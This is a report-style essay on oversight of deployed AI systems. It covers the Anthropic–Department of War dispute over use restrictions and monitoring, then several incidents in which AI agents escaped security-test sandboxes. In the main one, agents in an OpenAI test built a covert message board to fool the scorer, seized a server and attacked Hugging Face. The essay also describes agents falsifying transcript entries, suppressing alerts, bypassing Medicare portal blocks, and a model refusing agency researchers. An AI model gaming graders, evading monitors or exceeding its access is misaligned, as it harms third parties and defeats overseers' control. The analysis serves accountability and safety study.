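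This policy was "a purely contractual limit", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic couldn't see the department's prompts, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model after delivery. Claude Gov had a monitoring tool that recorded a risk score for prompts, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the tool couldn't block anything.

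Suppose an agency bought phone-location records from a data broker and asked Claude Gov to list everyone who had attended a protest. The tool might give the prompt a high score, but Anthropic would learn of the breach only if somebody told it.

In autumn 2025, the department wanted to put Claude on a new platform, GenAI.mil, and asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every department contract for AI services.

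### What the two sides said about oversight

The department accused Anthropic of seeking control over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, wrote that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a restriction. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other say over operations.

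Anthropic was offering the phone call as a way around the restriction, since the contract would otherwise have forbidden the use. The department's alarm was still understandable, because an officer under attack can't wait for a company to pick up.

Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive, speaking to a software vendor that supports the department, had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. He didn't say whether the executive's concern was about law, ethics or Claude's reliability. Before the department took action against Anthropic, Amodei told it that the company had no objection to that use. A developer that receives no telemetry (usage data that a product sends back to its maker) has few ways to ask about a use except through the companies between it and the user, and here one such question became part of the case against Anthropic.

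According to the court, the negotiators argued about which uses the contract should allow, not about how anyone would check compliance. Amodei had publicly conceded that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. Hegseth said other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department.

### The supply-chain-risk designation

On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, which would let the department exclude it from sensitive systems, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation. The formal designation followed on 3 March under section 3252 of Title 10 and the Federal Acquisition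 Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA).

Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court, and the government's description of the risk changed over time. On 17 March, Michael declared that Anthropic might well switch Claude off before or during an operation. A week later, he discussed only the risk from model updates. By the summer, the government's lawyers were telling the California court that the department feared a "poisoned" new version, and that real-time access was not its true concern.

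The California court answered that the department and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before use, and that many defence vendors could hide something in an update. On 27 August, the court ruled that the section 3252 designation was unlawful and that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

In the other case, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, asked before oral argument whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery. On 25 September, two of the three judges upheld the FASCSA designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design", as quoted in the Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

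The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains how the two courts could reach different results without contradicting each other. The appeals court accepted that section 3252 may require a bad motive and that Anthropic had none, but held that FASCSA doesn't require one. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought it did. The majority relied partly on an incident in which Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, apparently the Centers for Disease Control (CDC). The California court noted that the CDC was using the commercial model, not Claude Gov.

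*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by another law firm, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that the government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates, a description that fits almost any developer.

The department can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence contracts, even though Anthropic won in California. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the petition still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed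 Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would grant it, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

The litigation gives developers an awkward incentive to limit their own access to deployed models. Anthropic's lack of access helped it in California, because a company that can't reach its model can hardly sabotage it in the middle of an operation. That argument would have been harder for a developer that could see the department's prompts live and act on them. Lawyers may now advise developers to ask for less access, much as Reed and colleagues expect regulated firms to prefer not knowing.

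### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached an agreement with the department on the day of Trump's order, and OpenAI says it has far more access than Anthropic had. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social-credit scoring. But the contract permits "all lawful purposes".

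| | Claude Gov | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | On the department's systems, supplied through other companies | In the cloud only, and not on devices in the field |
| Monitoring | A tool records risk scores that Anthropic can't see | OpenAI runs and updates its own classifiers |
| Developer's staff | Respond to the department's feedback and requests | Cleared engineers help the department, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop" |
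| Restrictions | Two, which apply even to lawful uses | Three red lines, with contract wording that relies heavily on existing law |

OpenAI says this design lets it "independently verify" that the department doesn't cross the red lines. That is plausible for some uses. A classifier could detect a request to follow a named American's movements, and a model that runs only in the cloud can't steer a drone that has lost its data link.

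Other breaches would be hard to detect from the prompts. Suppose the model ranks 40 vehicles in a satellite image by military importance, and separate software passes the list to a weapon. OpenAI's classifier would process only the image analysis, which wouldn't show whether an officer approved the strike. A table of phone locations would be similarly hard to classify without information about whose phones they were or how the agency got the data.

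The contract's wording makes verification even harder. It forbids the model from independently directing autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Even with a perfect record of the model's use, somebody would have to decide what the policy required in that case to determine whether there was a breach. OpenAI says the contract fixes these laws and policies as they stand today, but the published wording gives a date for the department's directive on autonomous weapons and none for "Department policy" in general.

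On 2 March, OpenAI published additional wording that prohibits deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. This would cover the protest example. OpenAI also said the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use its services. The new terms are an improvement, but they prohibit "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance, and a prompt doesn't always show the user's intention.

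According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Amodei called the agreed safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked to the press. He was writing about a competitor on the day the government cut off his own company, and before the March additions. His criticism also seems too sweeping, because a classifier that OpenAI runs should detect more than a usage policy that nobody checks.

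It is harder to say how much more, because the only public description comes from OpenAI, which doesn't say how long it keeps logs, whether its staff can read the prompts behind an alert, or who they may tell. An engineer with a security clearance who found a breach in a classified system couldn't simply describe it to OpenAI's board. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract over a violation, but it would need evidence, and what happened to the last supplier that resisted the department may discourage it from acting.

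OpenAI also has more technical control than Anthropic had, because it can change its classifiers while the department is using the model. If the ability to interfere were the main worry, OpenAI would be the riskier supplier. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, suggested at the May hearing that the main issue was trust, and spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines". Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI had accepted the lawful-purposes clause.

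The department could also choose among suppliers. By 1 May, it had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on classified systems, according to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*.

### Monitoring on an isolated network

Many classified networks have no connection to the internet. When an analyst uses a model on one of these networks, the prompt, the answer and any log stay there. In commercial use, the developer or a cloud host often keeps a temporary copy for abuse monitoring. Here the developer gets no such copy and no automatic error reports. If the model consistently mistranslated one dialect, the developer would find out only if the department told it.

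An audit right like the one EU banks must obtain would have limited use here, because the auditor would need a security clearance and permission to see the particular programme, and the customer controls both.

There are at least four ways to check how the customer uses the model without sending its prompts to the developer.

The agency could monitor itself, starting by assigning staff to read the prompts with the highest Claude Gov risk scores. No secrets would leave the network. This would probably catch an analyst who looked up his ex-wife, but it is unlikely to stop a surveillance programme that the reviewers' own superiors had approved.

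Vendor staff with security clearances can observe how the model is used from inside the agency. They know the model, so they can tell a malfunction from misuse and help fix the problem. But they depend on the agency for their clearances and access, and secrecy rules limit what they can report to their employer.

**The developer receives aggregate reports.** Each quarter, the agency could send the number of high-scoring prompts in each category, how many its staff reviewed and how many broke the contract. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing is similar in that it sends the company alerts without the prompts. The weakness is that the agency produces the figures. The totals may also be ambiguous, since an analyst studying another country's surveillance could set off the same alerts as one spying on Americans. Some totals might need to stay secret if a sudden rise could reveal an operation.

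**An inspector general reads the records.** Inspectors general audit an agency from within and report to its head and to Congress. They can have cleared staff, can demand records and have no commercial interest in the contract. But audits are slow, and the president can remove an inspector general. The logs must also still exist when the auditors arrive, so the contract or the agency's rules would have to set a retention period and prevent units from turning logging off.

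The government has a strong case against giving developers a live view of how their models are used. Every additional person with access could leak information, and commanders need to know that a tool will work when they need it. The government can also argue on democratic grounds that elected officials and the courts should decide which lawful operations go ahead. A company that disagrees can decline to sell, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

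The developers' case for seeing how their models are used starts with their knowledge of the product. Anthropic's tests may show that Claude is unreliable at a lawful task, and a general who hasn't seen them can't be expected to know that. Developers also make public promises about how people may use their models, and nobody can rely on those promises unless someone checks. In October, seventeen former national security officials made a related argument when they asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that they argued developers can't keep their safety commitments if "any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation".

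Much of the government's objection is to a supplier's power to stop an operation, and checking use afterwards doesn't require that power. Claude Gov's monitoring tool already records but can't intervene. If an inspector general could read its scores and the prompts behind them, and Anthropic received only quarterly totals, the company would have no veto and would see no operational details. This seems the best available compromise for a restriction like the ban on mass surveillance.

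Having an inspector check how the model is used would work less well under a contract that permitted every lawful use, because the inspector could then check only whether the use was legal, which is already part of the job. Quarterly totals also wouldn't help a developer fix a model that mistranslates a dialect. To help with that, the department would have to send examples it was willing to release, or let cleared engineers look at the failures on its own network.

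## The OpenAI–Hugging Face breach: who saw what, and who was told

A developer can also fail to see what its models do on its own computers. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI ran the test without a customer or outside evaluator, so it held most of the records of what the agents were doing. It did not link the agents to the intrusion until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

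The test used ExploitGym, a collection of 898 tasks in which a model has to attack a program through a specified flaw. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and offline. But the tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. They left each other messages on an internal server that supplied software packages, and some reached the internet through it.

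Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on this improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

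### The warnings in order

The table combines these two accounts with the victim's own, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date (2026) | Signal | Who held it | Who needed it | Why it went no further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent used a message board and reached the internet against the rules | The OpenAI team that observed it | OpenAI's incident leaders | OpenAI describes no escalation, and its incident leaders were still unaware of the board in early July |
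| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected a scan of the internal network | On-call responders, who traced it to an ExploitGym test and found the message board | Incident leaders | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of the package server | Responders, who found that agents had taken administrator control of it | The staff deciding whether to resume cyber tests | OpenAI repaired the server and resumed the tests on 7 July |
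| 8–10 July | Agents reached the internet again and shared Hugging Face users' exposed credentials | OpenAI, in stored transcripts and server data | OpenAI's security staff and Hugging Face | Nobody was monitoring the agents' reasoning traces |
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face's security data showed an intrusion | Hugging Face | OpenAI | Hugging Face didn't know whose agents they were |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion | The public | The OpenAI staff running the tests | OpenAI enquired the next day as a customer, to learn whether its own data was affected |
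| 19 July | A monitoring tool detected unusual account activity around the package server | OpenAI's security staff | Hugging Face | Nothing yet linked the alert to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere | OpenAI | Hugging Face | OpenAI passed it on the same day |

The first three warnings only had to be passed on within one company. The 27 June responders knew about the message board, but OpenAI says that on 5 and 6 July the leaders responsible for incident response were unaware of the board and of the significance of the agents' communication.

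ExploitGym rewards agents for attacking software, so a network scan can look like a normal part of the test, which makes the decision on 27 June easier to understand. But the responders had also found agents passing messages through a server meant only to supply software packages, which no task required.

OpenAI reacted much more strongly on 5 July, when staff took the server offline, saved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. The next day they reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the server software. These steps dealt with the weakness the agents had used, but not with why they kept looking for one. Within about a day of the tests resuming, agents had reached the internet again by a different route.

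Hugging Face disclosed that the attacking agents appeared to run on a framework built for AI security research. Less than two weeks earlier, OpenAI had rebuilt a server because agents in a security test had taken it over. OpenAI therefore had reason to check its own tests, but it asked only about its data.

The two companies made the connection almost by accident. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) cites an August talk in which OpenAI said it had asked for credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been. Hugging Face then reported that the name of OpenAI's package server had appeared in its own investigation. Either company might have recognised the link sooner if it had seen the other's evidence.

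Even on 19 July, OpenAI took about five and a half hours after the alert to begin stopping the tests. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool's sensors.

### Absent, disabled and overruled monitoring

Before the incident, OpenAI already monitored reasoning traces, but mainly those of agents its staff used for coding. It had not extended this monitoring to research workloads such as ExploitGym. OpenAI recorded and kept the traces from that work, but nobody looked at them until after the attack. The agents had written openly in them about what they were doing. In one trace quoted by Wijk and colleagues, an agent wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board".

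OpenAI deliberately left out other safeguards. Its products have classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests, and leaving these on would have hidden how capable the models were. OpenAI could have let the classifiers record requests without blocking them. That would have been of limited help in detecting an agent that had left the test, because by OpenAI's account the classifiers would have flagged the high-risk work that ExploitGym itself asks for.

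A better candidate was auto-review, a mode in OpenAI's coding product in which a second model checks actions that need extra permissions. These tests ran without it, but OpenAI later applied it to some of the transcripts in preliminary experiments and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each.

The network alarms worked, and people with the authority to respond received them. On 27 June those people judged that the test could continue, and on 5 July they treated the takeover as a flaw to repair. More sensors would not have changed either judgement. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

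### What Hugging Face and Modal could see

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a system that uses language models to sort real threats from noise in its security data. The agents moved through its internal systems over a weekend. Afterwards the company changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that some signals had taken longer before.

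Hugging Face's records showed what the attackers did but not why. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later technical timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face rebuilt these from its own platform logs and from logs the agents had left on an outside machine they were using. It had no access to the agents' prompts or reasoning, and on 16 July it still couldn't say whether they ran on a hosted model whose restrictions someone had bypassed or an open model without restrictions.

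Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with leading commercial models through their APIs. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), and ran it on its own machines. Hugging Face says this allowed it to do in hours what would usually take days.

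Running the model on its own machines also let Hugging Face keep the evidence in-house. The logs contained working credentials, and an ordinary commercial API might have stored a copy for 30 days for abuse monitoring. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need it. That is good advice for a firm with the hardware, but a small firm may not be able to run a model this capable at short notice.

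Modal, which rents out computing capacity, had a more limited view. One of its customers ran a program there that was open to the internet without a password, and the agents took it over and used it as a base for attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI quotes Modal's statement that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way". The program was built to run code that users submitted for a security test, so from outside the container the agents' commands may have looked like ordinary use. The customer was better placed to notice an intruder, but only if it kept and read its own logs.

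Neither company had a contractual right to OpenAI's records of the test. The audit rights that EU banks must obtain let customers inspect suppliers, but here OpenAI was the customer, and its agents had attacked a supplier, Hugging Face.

Hugging Face had to rely on public pressure. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI on 25 July for "radical transparency", including releasing the details for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. A day earlier, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) had reported that OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date for it. OpenAI published the report in August.

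### What METR and Redwood Research could check

OpenAI also invited outsiders to examine its records. Under an agreement reached on 29 July, Wijk and colleagues spent six days at its offices over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free API credits to analyse the data. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

For the first visit, OpenAI selected about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out that the set was incomplete, and by the third visit OpenAI had added a second set of 1,196 that partly overlapped the first, using a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. In total, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with full reasoning traces and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

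It took the investigators until the third visit to learn that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was part of an agent's name. They had thought it meant a stage in one of the agents' projects. A later agent with the same name had coordinated hundreds of others.

OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry. It chose the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The agreement excluded earlier incidents during training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of its safeguards and how it had investigated. The inquiry therefore didn't cover the observation of late May or whether OpenAI's staff should have stopped the test on 27 June. On those points the public has only OpenAI's account. OpenAI says CrowdStrike, a security company, helped validate its key findings, but CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI's lawyers.

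OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published findings, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed 30 direct quotations from reasoning traces, and the investigators had to paraphrase others. They said that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They stand by their findings, but admitted that worry about harsh treatment discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. The admission is useful because any evaluator who depends on a company's invitation faces the same pressure.

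Several things remained beyond their reach:

- They could request data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves.
- They could not question the main model, because OpenAI had locked it away.
- They estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, partly because resets had erased some of it.
- OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, by which time agents had gained enough control to alter it. The investigators think this unlikely but couldn't rule it out.

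The transcripts were also too long for people to read in full, so the investigators gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found mistakes in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them. They said they could not have done an investigation on this scale in the time available without it.

At least 96 of the transcripts contained false entries. Agents had found a way to run one command while the transcript recorded another. All the examples the investigators found were small trials, such as printing a test word, but a more careful forgery would be harder to spot. OpenAI wrote that no tampering it observed had affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. That is hard to reconcile with the false entries unless OpenAI was referring to different logs. A transcript is weaker evidence if the agent can change it,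 however long the company keeps it.

### Faster alerts, on OpenAI's own figures

OpenAI now aims to monitor reasoning traces wherever a model can use tools, and to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity appears. The most severe alerts page them at any hour. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

This last rule addresses the mistake of 27 June more directly than the new monitoring does. The on-call staff let the test run that day because they saw no need to stop it, whereas under the new rule they would need a reason to let it continue. For now, the agents keep working while people decide, but OpenAI says it is building a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers.

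In its technical report, OpenAI claimed that the new monitoring system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It later reported that in a replay of the incident, the new monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape. OpenAI also says that in September its monitoring flagged a new case within 15 minutes.

OpenAI measured both figures itself. The replay is the weaker evidence, because OpenAI already knew what the agents had done when it built the system, and a monitor should do well on the case that prompted it. The September case was live, so it is stronger evidence, but one case is little evidence of how often the system misses something. Outsiders also can't learn from either figure how many false alarms the staff have to deal with, and a team that gets too many will start to dismiss alarms.

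An alert within 15 minutes doesn't help if the agent can block it. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an Associated Press story in Broadband Breakfast, reports OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

### From the review of old records to the Medicare portal

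After the attack, OpenAI searched its records of earlier training and testing for similar behaviour. It says it reviewed about 50 petabytes of data and informed more than 100 organisations. One was Services Australia, the government agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine got past the blocks on Medicare's statistics portal and opened non-public files. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company found no evidence of access to patient records. Australian ministers described the effects as minor.

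The Australian government's systems hadn't detected the access. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would look into why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Australia therefore depended on OpenAI to find and report the breach.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Guardian and other outlets, gives most of the dates. OpenAI found the activity in mid-August. On 10 September, it emailed five paragraphs to a public inbox that Services Australia checked once a day. Staff read the email on 11 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber intelligence agency, on 15 September. They first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. The prime minister's office had heard only the weekend before, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI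 Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

The email came 84 days after the access. OpenAI did not know about the access for roughly the first eight weeks, a period that better monitoring could have shortened. After OpenAI knew, almost four more weeks passed before the agency did, and no monitoring system would have shortened that delay. The Australian government then took several days to get the message to its own security experts.

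OpenAI could find the breach only because it had kept its records from June. If it had deleted them after 30 days, as many services do with customers' prompts, they would have been gone by mid-July, before the review began.

Hugging Face got much faster notice, on the day OpenAI found its credentials. But OpenAI needed information from Hugging Face at that point, and Hugging Face knew it had an intrusion to explain. Services Australia wasn't looking for an intrusion, so there was no similar pressure to talk.

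Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" and called the method of notification unacceptable. OpenAI replied that it had wanted to finish its investigation first so it could give agencies a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Waiting has some merit because early warnings can be wrong, and more than 100 vague ones could waste a lot of people's time. But an agency that is warned early can check its own logs while the developer is still investigating, and those logs may be deleted in the meantime.

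Australia and Singapore have both sought notification rules since the breach. To have helped Services Australia, a rule would have had to set a deadline that ran from when OpenAI first had good reason to suspect unauthorised access, not from when it finished investigating. The rule would also have needed to name a recipient, such as the Signals Directorate, because otherwise an email to a general inbox would meet the deadline. Rules on personal data would probably not have applied to file names and aggregate statistics, and it is also unclear whether laws on reporting AI incidents cover models that a developer uses only internally.

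### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court (*People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*). The complaint also names OpenAI Group PBC and leaves room to add up to 100 more defendants, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The state is suing under its Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and for public nuisance.

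Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to secure and monitor its tests. He says it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, while assuring the public that it ran tests under strict controls and constant oversight (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

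OpenAI's own dates give this allegation some support. By 5 July, its staff knew that agents in a security test had taken over an internal server, and two days later they resumed the tests. In OpenAI's defence, its staff had repaired the flaw they knew about, and the agents then escaped through another that neither OpenAI nor the software's maker knew about. The case could depend partly on what OpenAI should have foreseen: the particular flaw, or the likelihood that its agents would find another.

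The claims about disclosure are broader. Bonta says OpenAI's promises about safety were deceptive and that its lack of transparency has kept the full extent of the violations unknown. The state also says OpenAI told it of more than 80 occasions when the company lost control of agents during testing. IBTimes UK notes that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta's office had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October. A subpoena can produce records that neither Hugging Face nor METR had a right to demand, though the public may see them only if they come out in court.

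Neither claim is based on a duty to notify victims. The state may win on the disclosure allegations because OpenAI misled the public about its testing, but that ruling wouldn't settle how soon OpenAI should have emailed Services Australia. British Columbia's case is closer to that question. It alleges that OpenAI failed to report violent activity on ChatGPT by a person who later carried out a school shooting, according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

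Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that California wants the court to order OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure test environments. The state also seeks any profits from the alleged misconduct and a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. Courts may count violations in different ways, but if each of the 80 incidents counted as one, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant, a trivial sum for OpenAI. An order on monitoring would matter far more, because a judge could then enforce practices that OpenAI has so far adopted voluntarily.

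OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit singled the company out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards. When the suit was filed, no court had ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law.

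## Tests run by outside evaluators

OpenAI alone ran the test that led to the Hugging Face breach. Developers also give their models to outside evaluators, partly because a company is a poor judge of its own product. Evaluators need access to the models, and someone has to monitor the activity their tests create. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) describes Irregular as a start-up that the top AI developers trust to evaluate their models. From April 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google got into real companies' systems during tests with Irregular, and nobody noticed until late July.

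### The Irregular tests

Irregular built the test environments. Each simulated a fictional company, and the model had to break in and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that Anthropic's prompt told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access. Because of a "misunderstanding" between the two companies, the machines were online, so Claude sometimes reached a real company while looking for its target. In one test, the fictional company had the same name as a real web domain.

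Anthropic therefore controlled what the model was told about the network, Irregular controlled the network itself, and neither noticed that the two didn't match. Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", as quoted in Hamit's *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (2026). Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that internet access "was unintentionally made available" and promises a clearer process for agreeing on each test's setup with customers.

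Anthropic had transcripts of its models' runs, and Irregular had logs from its environments. OpenAI (2026) bases its account of what its model did on Irregular's investigation, which suggests that OpenAI depended on Irregular's records. Irregular was the only company that worked with all four developers, so it was best placed to see that they had the same problem.

Nobody was watching the tests closely enough as they ran. Anthropic had switched off the classifiers and monitoring it normally uses against misuse to measure what the models could do, so the test requests received less screening than an ordinary customer's would have.

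| Developer | When it happened | Who found it | When the developer knew | When the public knew | Who told the affected companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | From April | Anthropic, in its own transcripts | 23–24 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| OpenAI | May, by one press account | Irregular told OpenAI | 29 July | 4 August | OpenAI says they know, but not who told them |
| Meta | May, by the same account | Irregular told Meta | Late July | 5 August | Irregular says it made sure they knew |
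| Google | May | Irregular told Google | Late July | 18 September | Google says it made sure they knew |

The press account, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026), dates all the incidents to May, but Anthropic says its earliest were in April.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed an unrelated breach, the Hugging Face attack, which prompted Anthropic to start reviewing its own records on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests that day and had identified three incidents by 24 July. It told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July. If OpenAI had not disclosed the Hugging Face attack, the other developers might have taken much longer to find out.

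Irregular argues that these logs are hard to monitor. The incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Ordinary security tools also flag most of what a model does in a hacking test. Anthropic found the problem in six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, so a spot check of a random 1% would have had only about a 6% chance of including any of the six.

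A simple alarm on network traffic could have caught this fault without anyone judging whether an attack was legitimate, because an environment that should be offline should make no connections to outside addresses. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec says of such monitoring that "this is essentially the job they’re supposed to be performing".

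Anthropic accepts that real-time monitoring would have revealed the problem sooner and that both companies could have reviewed the logs more thoroughly. It says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This again follows the outcome principle, because the developer is answering for an environment that someone else built. An August letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) similarly questioned Meta's own containment and real-time detection, even though Irregular had made the mistake.

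Anthropic tried to contact the three affected organisations on 27 July. It reached two, neither of which had noticed the intrusion, and was still trying to reach the third when it published its account. The accounts are less clear about who contacted the affected organisations in the other developers' cases. In their accounts, Anthropic, OpenAI and Irregular don't mention a contract term that assigned responsibility for notifying them. According to The Record, Irregular didn't say in its post whether anyone had told the affected companies. The post now includes a statement that Irregular ensured they knew, which Irregular may have added later.

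Irregular also says the problem "originated from a single evaluation scenario" and that the later disclosures were not materially separate incidents. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, which says its three incidents each involved a different scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that a shared cause doesn't make several intrusions a single incident. The distinction matters to the affected companies because each needs to know what happened on its own systems.

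### The UK institute's July runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a similar problem much faster in its own tests. On 25 July it began asking models from OpenAI and Anthropic to break into simulated networks. It gave them internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would, and it switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers.

AISI later counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Two were by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which among other things registered accounts with outside services. The other 17 were by another developer's models, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that Claude Mythos 5 was involved.

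On 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers. Staff stopped the tests and contained the activity within about an hour. AISI had kept enough records to identify which model took each action. In its public report of 4 August, AISI named the models, described the incidents and gave the times of detection. It also committed to an independent review. A spokesperson told The Record that AISI had found no harm and had notified the people and platforms affected.

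The comparison is a little unfair to Irregular. Misbehaviour in 8% of runs is much easier to detect than misbehaviour in fewer than one in 10,000. AISI also knew that its agents were online, so it had a reason to watch their traffic, while Irregular thought its environment was closed. But an environment that is thought to be closed needs an alarm too, because that belief can be wrong.

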